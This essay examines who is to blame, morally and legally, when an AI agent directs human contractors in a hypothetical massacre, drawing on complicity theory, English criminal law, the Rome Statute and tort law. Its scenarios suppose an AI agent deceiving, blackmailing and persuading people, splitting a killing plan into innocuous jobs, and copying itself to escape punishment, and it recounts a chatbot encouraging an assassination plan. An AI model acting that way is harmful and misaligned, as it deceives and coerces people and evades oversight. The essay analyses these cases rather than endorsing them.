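About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. The city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, so each could say that he had made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raid to argue that this is no defence. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), he argues that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. He writes that this holds "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

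For Kutz, participating means intending to do one's part in something a group is doing, as when one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese. If the three contractors who know the plan intend to do their part in it, each is accountable for all hundred deaths. The 175 are not accountable because they have no such intention; a cleaner, for example, means only to clean a warehouse.

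Kutz's test is harder to apply to the twenty. His closest example is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz counts him as complicit because he keeps working with the company. A driver who makes a dozen secret deliveries looks much like the engineer, but one who makes a single delivery has barely any connection to the project.

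Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies on psychology. He thinks people in the engineer's position can't sincerely see their work as separate from its purpose, but some people deceive themselves very well. She would instead ask whether it makes sense for a person to call their job harmless, given what the organisation does. "I only deliver crates" makes sense for most couriers, but it makes less sense for one who accepts ten times the normal pay from a client who won't answer an obvious question. However, she designed her account for people with professional roles, and someone hired for an afternoon hardly has one.

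### Contributing without joining

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think Kutz's conditions for complicity are too strict. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they distinguish many ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and a person can likewise contribute to a massacre without joining the group that commits it.

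Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The person's contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. They must know that they are contributing, or be at fault for not knowing. They must also know that what they are contributing to is wrong, or be at fault for not knowing that. These conditions give a clearer answer about the twenty, who are complicit if they could and should have found out. They also cover a contractor who knows about the killing but has nothing against the victims and only wants the money.

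How much blame a helper deserves then depends on several factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, combines in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here means how voluntarily a person acted and how much they knew. Suppose the badness of the massacre counts as 1 and each job as a contribution of 0.5. A fully responsible helper who wants the victims to die gets a blame score of 1.5, and one who only wants the money gets 0.5. A suspicious driver whose responsibility is 0.4, and who doesn't want anyone to die, gets 0.2. A cleaner with no responsibility gets 0. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure blame so precisely, but they show that a helper can deserve blame without sharing the killer's purpose.

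The formula includes how bad the killing is but not how blameworthy the killer is. In Lepora and Goodin's example of the difference, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame. So a helper's guilt needn't depend on whether the AI agent can be guilty.

Complicity means contributing to *someone else's* wrongdoing, so if an AI can't do wrong any more than a flood can, the contractors may have nobody to be complicit with. That wouldn't excuse the three who know, because a person who knowingly directs a flood towards a village is a killer in his own right, and so are people who knowingly help a machine to kill.

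### Contributions too small to notice

An agent might split the work so finely that no single job seems to matter. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with each victim attached to an instrument. Each torturer presses a button once, which turns up every instrument by one step. No victim can feel the difference one step makes, but a thousand steps cause severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone, even though each could claim to have hurt nobody.

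Parfit's less controversial explanation is that the torturers cause the suffering together. On this view, a member of a group acts wrongly if people will suffer when enough members act the same way, and will suffer most when all of them do. Each member must also know this and believe that enough of the others will act. The three who know the plan meet this condition, but the twenty do not. That doesn't clear the twenty, because Parfit's principle allows for other ways of acting wrongly.

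His argument also applies to their silence. Suppose each of the twenty would have had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan by asking questions. If all of them had asked, the chance of exposure would have been 88 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of saving a hundred people is worth as much, on average, as saving ten for certain, even though a driver's own question would probably have achieved nothing.

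McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, doubts that it matters whether Parfit's torturers act as a group. He compares them with a thousand people who each give a slight shock to a different thousand victims, so that a million people each feel a brief annoyance. Each person inflicts as much total pain as one of the torturers, but what they do is less seriously wrong because no victim suffers agony. McMahan concludes that an act's wrongness depends partly on how great a harm the person knowingly adds to. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from fellow torturers or from insect bites.

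McMahan's view applies well to the contractors, since most of them have never heard of one another and their employer is a machine. If McMahan is right, people who knowingly contribute to a massacre can't excuse themselves by saying that they worked alone or that software did the rest.

The theories agree about most of the contractors, but not about the twenty.

| Author | Three who know | Twenty who suspect | 175 with no reason to suspect | Two under blackmail |
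|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Responsible | Responsible for the deaths if serious violence was a likely explanation | Not responsible | Depends on what else they could realistically have done |
| Kutz | Accountable for all the deaths if they meant to do their part | Probably accountable if they kept working for the client; unclear after one job | Not accountable | The technician probably is, in some form; unclear for the caretaker |
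| Lepora and Goodin | To blame, especially if they wanted the deaths | To blame if they could and should have found out | Not to blame | To blame only as far as they acted voluntarily |
| Parfit | Acting wrongly, however small their contribution | Not settled by his principle | Not condemned by his principle | His principle does not deal with threats |

### Why blame does not run out

How responsible someone is for a death depends on what they did, how freely they did it and what they could foresee, not on how responsible anyone else is. If 200 people helped to kill, their number alone doesn't reduce the blame each of them bears, or the developer's. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 against treating blame as a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others, a mistake now called the "pie fallacy".

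If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is less guilty because the other also fired. Similarly, each of the three people who know the plan would not be three times as guilty if the other two were innocent. A developer who recklessly released the agent is no less reckless because some contractors also behaved badly.

The idea that blame divides like a pie may be attractive because money does divide that way. If victims' relatives are owed a fixed sum in compensation, the more one defendant pays, the less the others have to.

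The argument is harder when no single act is enough to kill. Suppose it takes both assassins' bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is as responsible as he would have been if he had killed the victim alone, since every killing depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. Others reply that each assassin only partly caused the death and is therefore somewhat less responsible for it. The contractors are more like these assassins, because a crate kills nobody until other people have done their jobs. That may reduce a driver's responsibility, but not because the other contractors are also guilty, since his part would be just as small if robots had done the rest.

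Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula in 2004 that captures some of the opposing intuition. They set a person's degree of responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that person. If a committee passes a motion by 5 votes to 4, each supporter's vote was decisive, so each scores 1. If it passes by 9 to 0, four other votes would have to change before a given supporter's vote was decisive, so each scores one fifth.

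Under this formula, spare workers lower a contractor's score, but a larger workforce alone does not. If the plan needs all 200 jobs and has no spare workers, everyone scores 1, including the innocent cleaners, because the formula measures only causal responsibility. If the agent hires two people for every job and either would be enough, everyone scores one half. A person who knowingly does a job that someone else was also doing has only a version of the excuse that Thompson rejects.

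### Why people feel less responsible in a group

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom to what seemed to be other students. One of these supposed students, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of the students who thought nobody else could hear had gone for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five real bystanders each had an independent 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would be 84 per cent, so the victim would be no safer with five bystanders than with one.

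Dividing the work can have a similar effect. In one version of Milgram's experiments, participants did a secondary task while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in a version where participants gave the shocks themselves.

The twenty suspicious contractors don't know about one another, so none can rely on the others to act. But each may assume that the platform has checked the client, or that a person is supervising the agent.

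Observers also judge people more leniently for harm they cause as part of a group. Anita Keshmirian and colleagues reported in 2022 that participants assigned less punishment to someone who had caused a death with others than to someone who had done so alone. Participants showed no such leniency for failed attempts, which suggests they thought each group member had caused less of the death, not that acting together made anyone's intentions less bad.

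These judgements are weak evidence for the pie picture, though its defenders could cite them. The same tendency would lead people to excuse each of Parfit's torturers, and it gives anyone planning a massacre a reason to recruit more helpers. Diffusion of responsibility explains why decent people might go along with a terrible project, but it is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve.

### Threats

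According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery, since she knowingly contributes to it, but she isn't to blame.

The technician's excuse is much weaker, because he could have refused and put up with the embarrassment. Thompson notes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The technician also had two bad options, but one was far worse than the other. If the agent had credibly threatened to have the technician's daughter killed, many people would blame him much less, though some would still say he should have refused.

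The caretaker didn't know that anyone would die, but being blackmailed gave him better reason to suspect a crime than most of the twenty had. Fear may partly excuse him for saying nothing.

### When the manipulator is much cleverer

A helper might also argue that he could not have resisted an AI far more intelligent than he is. Whether this excuses him depends on what the AI did to him.

If the AI deceived him, he can plead ignorance, and the more skillful the deception, the stronger his plea. Lepora and Goodin point out that nobody is at fault for failing to discover something they had no way of discovering. An AI that forged every document and anticipated every question could leave a careful person with no sign that anything was wrong. He would then belong with the 175. The twenty can't plead ignorance in this way, because they were suspicious despite the agent's deception.

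Persuasion is different because the helper understands what he is doing. Suppose the AI told one of the three exactly what the project was for and convinced him that the victims deserved to die. He acted on reasons, even if they were terrible. A follower won over by a human fanatic's brilliant speeches is still to blame, and it is hard to see why an equally persuasive machine would change that. He may deserve somewhat less blame if he was lonely or ill and the AI spent months persuading him, since his ability to weigh reasons may have suffered.

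An AI's influence would fully excuse a helper only if the AI bypassed his judgement altogether, as a hypnotist might make a man pull a lever. There is no good evidence that an AI can do this. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments remained free to reject the AI's arguments.

In some intermediate cases, an AI might lie about the facts and then argue from the lies, for example by convincing a contractor that the victims were about to commit a massacre. The contractor is largely a victim of deception if he had good reason to believe this, but not if he believed it because he wanted to.

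### When to ask what a job is for

Nobody can investigate every job they take. A courier who insisted on knowing what every parcel was for would soon be out of work, and clients often have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as a surprise party or an unreleased product. The 175 people therefore did nothing wrong by not asking what their work was for.

The duty to ask becomes stronger as the warning signs and the possible harm increase. Parfit argues that even a tiny chance matters "when the stakes are very high", as when engineers design a nuclear reactor. Suppose a driver has reason to think his crate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being part of a plan to kill a hundred people, and a ten-minute check would reveal the plan. Ten such checks, taking less than two hours in all, would save one life on average. For an ordinary parcel the chance might be one in a billion. Couriers would have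 to make ten million checks to save one life, which is about 800 years of full-time work.

Most people can't estimate the chance that a job will contribute to mass harm, but they can notice when it is very different from their other jobs. A chemist has to ask questions sooner than a driver, because her expertise may let her recognise a danger the driver could not.

Asking the agent is rarely enough, since the agent is the one under suspicion and can invent an answer. When the agent in AISI's exercise tried to talk Sinan Can Demir out of his warning, he tested the code himself, which was a better check. A driver who can't independently check a client's story can still turn down the job, and can report it if the signs are serious.

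Asking would not always have helped. Suppose one of the twenty drivers would have found only ordinary machine parts in his crate, and could not have learned their purpose by inquiring further. He was wrong not to look, but it is doubtful that he is to blame for the deaths, because looking would not have revealed the plan. Another driver, whose crate would have revealed it, may have been no more careless and yet be to blame for far more. Anyone who finds this unfair must either blame both drivers for the deaths or blame both only for not looking.

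### More helpers, less knowledge

Suppose the agent divides the same project into 2,000 jobs, each so small and ordinary that only the three people who know the plan have any reason to suspect anything. There are now ten times as many helpers. The three are as guilty as before, but fewer helpers are guilty overall, because the drivers who would have been suspicious now see too little to raise a question.

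Suppose the agent keeps its original 200 contractors but, halfway through, tells them all what the project is for. Everyone who freely continues becomes a knowing helper, so the number of guilty people could rise from a couple of dozen to nearly 200 without the agent hiring anyone else.

The number of helpers matters to blame mainly because it can change what each person knows and controls. When work is divided among more people, each usually sees less of it, and when there are spare workers, one refusal is less likely to stop it. Whether a particular contractor is to blame depends on what he understood, what he could have found out and whether he was free to refuse.

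## Criminal law when an AI directs people

The three contractors who knew about the killing would probably go to prison if the police found them. To convict them, a prosecutor would normally have to prove a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). For murder in England, the guilty act is causing someone's death, and the guilty mind is intending to kill or cause really serious injury.

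When an AI agent directs contractors, the agent does the planning and the contractors carry out the acts. The law treats the agent as property. Courts have centuries of experience with crimes that one person planned and another carried out, but the planner was always human.

### Accessories

English lawyers call a person who helps or encourages a crime an accessory, and the person who carries it out the principal. Both are guilty of the same offence. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), a UK Supreme Court judgment, gives the example of a bank robber's lookout, who is as guilty as the robber with the shotgun. Someone who paid for the robbery and stayed at home is equally guilty. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the help made a difference, so a contractor who knew the plan can't escape liability by arguing that the AI agent would have hired somebody else.

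An accessory must intend to help, however, and must know the facts that make the act a crime. In a 1950 case that Hughes and Toulson discuss, a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale did not know about the extra payment, so a court quashed their convictions. But an accessory needn't know every detail. A man called Maxwell was convicted for guiding a car of terrorists to a country inn in Northern Ireland. He knew that they would attack it, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire.

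Convicting someone as an accessory also normally requires showing that another person committed the crime, and an AI agent can't commit a crime under current law. A contractor who knowingly delivered one part for a killing machine might argue that he can't be an accessory to murder because nobody committed murder. The prosecutor could reply that the contractor caused the deaths himself, since no other person's free choice came between his delivery and the killing.

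### Innocent agents

In the 1570s John Saunders tried to kill his wife with a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their small daughter, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder even though his wife had passed the child the apple, because she knew nothing about the poison and was what lawyers call an innocent agent. Archer, who had advised Saunders to use poison, was not an accessory to the child's murder, because Saunders had stood by while someone other than the intended victim ate the apple. Under the modern rule, an accessory who agreed on one victim is not liable if the principal deliberately attacks another (Ormerod 2016).

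The usual modern example is the 1975 case *Regina v Cogan and Another*. Leak got his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife against her will, and Cogan believed that she consented. The Court of Appeal upheld Leak's conviction because he was using Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp, uses this case to show that a mistaken belief can protect a hired worker, but wrongly states that Cogan was never charged. A jury convicted Cogan because his belief was unreasonable, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*. He won his appeal only because another court had meanwhile ruled that even an unreasonable belief was a defence. Parliament changed that rule in 2003, so a man with Cogan's belief would be guilty today.

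A contractor's careless mistake therefore protects him from a murder charge, which requires intention, but may not protect him from a charge of gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution would have to show that he owed the victims a duty of care and fell far below it when there was an obvious and serious risk of death. It would not have to show that he noticed the risk.

If a user tells an AI agent to kill a hundred people and the AI does it through contractors who know nothing of the plan, the user is the murderer. The contractors are the user's innocent agents, and the AI is something like a weapon. If the user gave the AI an innocent task and it still had people killed this way, the contractors are just as innocent, but no guilty person was using them.

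A contractor who knows what he is doing can complicate the case against the people who set events in motion. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied heroin to someone who injected it himself and died, because the victim's free and informed choice was an intervening act. A developer could similarly argue that a contractor who knowingly joined a massacre broke the chain of causation, but not that a contractor who was unaware he was taking part in one did so.

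### Suspicion and threats

Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning about a crime as though he knew about it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In 1976 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Charles Jewell, who had driven a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He admitted noticing the compartment but claimed not to know what was in it. Under the general test that the US Supreme Court stated in 2011, the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. English courts follow a similar principle.

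Pay at ten times the normal rate would help to prove that the twenty suspicious contractors believed something was wrong. But wilful blindness requires a belief about the crime charged. A driver who was almost sure that his crate held smuggled cigarettes was wilfully blind to smuggling, not to murder, and a driver who was merely careless wasn't wilfully blind. The doctrine therefore covers fewer of the twenty than Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, which includes people who should have found out.

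A court may judge the two blackmailed contractors more harshly than a philosopher would. English law accepts duress as a defence only if the threat was of death or serious injury, so a threat to publish private messages doesn't count. Even a threat of death is no defence to murder. In 1975 the House of Lords allowed the defence for a man whom the IRA had ordered to drive the gunmen who killed a policeman, but it overruled that decision in 1987. The technician, who knew that people would die, would have to hope for leniency from the prosecutor. The caretaker could argue that he didn't intend anyone to be killed.

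### Krook's twenty outcomes

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which Krook published in April 2026, applies English law to five scenarios. In one, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired help. In another, a user gets round an agent's safeguards and has it help him rob a bank. The other three involve a user nobody can identify, a group of users who may each know only part of the plan, and several agents that recruit one another and work in separate cells. The table lists who Krook thinks would be liable in each.

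| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns to crime by itself | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
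| Several agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. He seems to have counted the two developers whose liability he rated "unlikely" as conditional and the one he rated "very unlikely" as not liable. He concludes that criminal law has a clear responsibility gap.

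The count depends on which scenarios he chose. If he had added five more in which a user orders a crime, such as arson or fraud, clear liability would have risen from one outcome in 20 to six in 40. Five of his nine negative outcomes concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario under current law. Four of the other 15 outcomes are negative. One of those four concerns the unknown user, who may be guilty of a serious crime but escapes because the police can't find him.

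The figures also count parties rather than crimes, so nine negative outcomes don't mean nine crimes without a culprit. If every hired worker is innocent, the only scenario in the table where no human can be guilty is the one in which the agent turns to crime by itself. When the user is unknown, a conviction is unlikely but possible, and in the last two scenarios it depends on what the users intended. Krook's table is useful for showing where prosecutors would have trouble, but not how often.

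### Two changes in the law

Krook writes that a user who orders one crime is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. That rule comes from *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 case about accomplices. The UK Supreme Court abandoned it as an error in *Jogee*, according to the court's press summary (2016). Foresight is now only evidence, though sometimes strong evidence, that an accessory intended to help or encourage the crime.

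Suppose a user tells an agent to have an empty warehouse burned down, and the agent also has an occupied hostel burned down, killing people inside. Under the old rule, a user who foresaw that this might happen could have been an accessory to murder. Since *Jogee*, a prosecutor must prove that he intended to help or encourage a killing or serious injury, and he can't be guilty of murder as a principal without a similar intention. He might still be guilty of manslaughter, because he ordered a dangerous crime and people died. But when an agent goes further than its user wanted, *Jogee* makes the gap in the law of murder wider than Krook supposes.

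The other change narrows the gap. Krook states that if a user gives up his plan to rob a bank, the workers who helped him prepare are immune unless they encouraged him. He cites a 2006 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, but Parliament changed the law the following year. Under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime if he believes that the crime will happen and that his act will assist it. He is guilty even if nobody commits the crime, and he can go to prison for life if the crime is murder.

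A contractor who knowingly rents a van for a massacre can therefore be guilty even if the police prevent the massacre. This is valuable for mass harm because prosecutors can charge people before anyone dies. The offence doesn't cover a driver who only suspects that the crime will happen, because he must believe that it will. The Act also gives a defence to people who can prove that they acted reasonably.

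If a user tries to get unwitting people to kill, their innocence does not protect him, because a court can rely on his guilty mind instead of theirs. His liability is less clear if he gives the order to an AI agent and the agent refuses. The *Serious Crime Act 2007* requires an act that would be an offence if somebody did it, and its text leaves open whether a machine could count as somebody. Laws against preparing terrorism might cover him anyway.

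The Act might even apply to developers. One of its offences covers a person who believes that their act will assist one or more of several crimes but does not know which, and a company with hundreds of millions of users almost certainly believes that some of them are criminals. The defence of acting reasonably would probably protect a careful company. The prosecution in a mass killing case would also have to show that the company believed a massacre would happen, not just that one might. Convictions may be harder to get than the wording suggests, since the Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) criticised these offences as "tortuous".

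Corporate manslaughter is a more promising charge against a developer whose AI agent has caused deaths. Under UK law since 2008, a company commits this crime if the way it organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, and if its senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. Prosecutors don't have to show that any individual manager intended or foresaw the deaths. However, the punishment is mainly a fine, and nobody goes to prison for the company's crime.

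### Encouragement from a chatbot

Krook's example of an AI acting as an accessory is the chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with the chatbot, a companion named Sarai that he had created on the app Replika, according to BBC News' *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he told Sarai that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise." It also told him that he could do it even if she was at Windsor, according to Vice's *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged by AI Chatbot*.

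The judge did not find that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook writes that he did. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Hilliard (2023) recorded the opinions of two psychiatrists on the point. One thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The other thought that the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions.

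Hilliard's findings suggest that the cause predated the chatbot. Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and he bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. But Hilliard also found that by Christmas Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital, and made no finding about Replika's responsibility.

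The chatbot, Sarai, may also have helped end the attack. Two weeks earlier, it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that account.

If Sarai had been a human friend, the lack of a finding about causation would not have been a defence. Encouragement can make someone an accessory even if it has no effect, and Krook cites a 1997 case in which the court thought it would be enough if a woman's husband said "oh goody" to a man who planned to kill her. But a human accessory must intend to encourage the crime, and nobody has shown that a chatbot intends anything in that sense. Chail was also a knowing perpetrator who brought his plan to the AI, so his case is weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit someone who had no such plan.

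### Leaders who kill through an organisation

Leaders responsible for thousands of deaths have usually killed nobody themselves. Under article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is criminally responsible for a crime he commits alone, jointly with others, or through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The article therefore covers both a leader who uses innocent people, as Leak used Cogan, and one who uses willing killers.

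Committing a crime through a willing killer is harder to explain, because the killer made his own choice. Claus Roxin, a German legal scholar, proposed an answer in 1963, soon after the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. He argued that in some organisations a leader controls the killing because if one subordinate refuses the order, another will carry it out. Roxin required that the leader have the power to give orders, that the subordinates be replaceable, and that the organisation operate outside the law. Under his theory, the leader and the man who fires the shot are then both perpetrators.

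Roxin's theory fits the case of Reserve Police Battalion 101 well, because the massacre at Józefów went ahead after about a dozen men had stepped out. It is a poor fit for the KGB's 1991 plan to storm the Russian parliament, where the plotters could not replace the unit that held back. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on the theory in 1994 when it convicted East German leaders of killings by border guards, and the International Criminal Court adopted a version of it in 2008. Christine Van den Wyngaert, a judge on the International Criminal Court, later objected that the court's statute refers to committing a crime through a person, not through an organisation.

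Roxin's theory explains how a leader can be a perpetrator even though a subordinate freely chose to pull the trigger. If robot soldiers make no free choices, the theory isn't needed for them, even though they would fit the subordinates' role in other ways, by obeying automatically and being easy to replace. A leader who orders robots to kill commits the crime himself, using them as a weapon. If he instead has an AI agent hire unwitting contractors, he commits the crime through them.

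Prosecution would be harder if the robots killed without an order. Article 28 makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The head of an AI company therefore can't be guilty through carelessness alone, though a general can.

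Even the general might escape liability, because article 28 applies to crimes that subordinates commit, and a robot without a guilty mind does not commit a crime. Judges could stretch the article to cover machines, but the statute requires them to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour. A second massacre would be easier to prosecute. Under article 30, a person intends a result if he is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and a general who sends out the same unrepaired robots again may well be aware of that.

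The court can try only individuals, and only for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation. If one user's agent killed a hundred people in peacetime, the case would probably belong in a national court.

### Punishing the AI

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli legal scholar, has argued since 2010 that an AI could itself be guilty of a crime. Companies already face criminal charges although they have no bodies, and he thinks courts could adapt punishments to machines, for example by deleting an AI or taking it out of use for a time.

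Krook considers this impractical. If a court punishes one running copy of an agent, its user can open a new chat. If the court punishes the whole model, it also punishes the copies that did nothing wrong. An agent may also be able to copy itself somewhere else. Deleting a dangerous model could still save lives, but regulators could order that without a trial, as they can order a recall of cars with faulty brakes. A conviction would also publicly declare that the AI was to blame, which its developer might welcome.

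Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2024 that the law should try to deter AI agents without blaming them, through a system of penalties separate from the criminal law. An agent that weighs costs and benefits doesn't need to feel guilt to avoid a penalty. If it expects to gain *G* from a crime, and there is a probability *p* that it will suffer a penalty *S*, it has reason to refrain when

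*p* × *S* > *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 200. A penalty that large might deter an agent tempted to commit fraud, provided its developer had trained it to care about penalties. Deterrence is weakest for the worst harms, because an agent that expects to kill or overpower everyone who could punish it can set *p* to zero, and then no penalty is large enough to deter it.

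### AI that refuses to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. The law could place duties on an agent without treating it as a full legal person. As Krook describes the proposal, developers might then have to ensure that their agents follow the law, and users might have to avoid agents that don't.

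This proposal would do more for potential victims than putting a machine on trial, since it is meant to prevent the crime. It resembles Davidson and colleagues' idea of robot soldiers that refuse unlawful orders, and people could get round it in some of the same ways. A user could also divide a plan among several agents. Renting a van is legal, so an agent given only that task would have no reason to refuse. A ruler who controls the legislature could make the killing legal, which would defeat the safeguard unless the agent also followed international law.

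If such an agent killed people anyway, a court would still need a human defendant. But a clear duty on developers would make one easier to identify, because prosecutors could show that a company skipped a required test without having to prove that it foresaw the killings.

### Liability without fault

Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty without intending harm or being careless. He compares a user with the keeper of a dangerous animal, who under English law must pay for the damage it does even after taking every precaution. He would also create an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards, make developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, and perhaps require hired workers to check suspicious instructions from AI agents.

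The animal comparison supports compensation better than punishment. A keeper whose tiger escapes has to compensate the victims, but he isn't guilty of murder just because it escaped. English law mostly reserves strict criminal liability for offences such as selling unsafe food or polluting a river, where the usual penalty is a fine. If a user asked an agent to book a holiday and the agent killed a hundred people, a small fine would seem absurd, but a long prison sentence would punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

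Limiting the offence to risks that are common knowledge makes it fairer, but it also restores much of the fault requirement. A user who ignores a danger that everyone knows about is usually negligent already. Krook concedes that his rule would probably depend on foreseeability in practice, because a user can't know that an agent is dangerous if it has never behaved dangerously.

Strict liability makes more sense for developers, who can test an agent before release and withdraw it afterwards. Krook compares them with chemical manufacturers, who can be guilty of polluting a river without intending to. Fines under strict liability could give a company reason to take more care than a rule requiring proof of negligence could force it to take. Recklessness is a more defensible standard for imprisoning the company's managers, because reckless managers would deserve blame.

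The offence of bypassing safeguards would let the police act before anyone was hurt. Its main drawback is that it would also apply to researchers who break safeguards to improve them, so Parliament would need to exempt them or require proof of a harmful purpose. The offence would not cover cases where an agent began committing crimes by itself even though its user had followed every instruction.

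## Civil liability and the new AI statutes

The relatives of the hundred dead could sue for compensation even if prosecutors charged nobody. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a civil claim usually has to be only more likely true than not. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury, can therefore require someone to pay compensation for deaths that a jury would not convict them of causing.

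The victims' relatives would probably sue the developer, because the AI agent owns nothing, the user may be impossible to find, and a contractor who delivers crates can't pay damages for a hundred deaths.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, the relatives would have to show that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is careless to leave out a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

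*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and would lower the chance of an AI agent killing a hundred people by 0.1 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figure American regulators use, the test is worth only $1 million, and the company can skip it without being careless. If the agent could kill a million people, the same test is worth $10 billion and skipping it would be careless, though judges rarely do this calculation openly.

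The relatives would also have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is difficult if nobody knows how to make such an agent safe. Strict liability would spare them this, because it doesn't require proof of carelessness. Courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to companies that sell defective products. The law is unsettled on whether either rule covers the release of an advanced AI model. Even in product cases, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which brings back much of the argument about carelessness.

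### When a later crime frees an earlier party

A developer's most natural defence is that someone else's decision to kill was an intervening act. Civil courts accept this argument less readily than criminal courts do, especially if the later act was the very danger that made the earlier conduct careless. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The court held the decorator liable because theft was the main danger of leaving the door unlocked.

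American courts have reached different results in suits against companies over mass killings committed by others. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, victims sued a manufacturer whose product the bombers had misused. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 because it considered the bombers' crime unforeseeable and independent of anything the company had done. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed relatives of people who died on 11 September 2001 to proceed against the airlines and Boeing. He thought a deadly crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers aboard or of fitting weak cockpit doors. The families who sued settled, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless.

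The different results suggest that much depends on how closely the earlier party's job was connected to the danger. Airlines screened passengers to stop hijackers, whereas the manufacturer sold an ordinary product to the public. An AI developer resembles the airlines if it has promised to block requests for help with killing and its filters fail. It is more like the manufacturer if its model only wrote a polite email that a murderer then sent.

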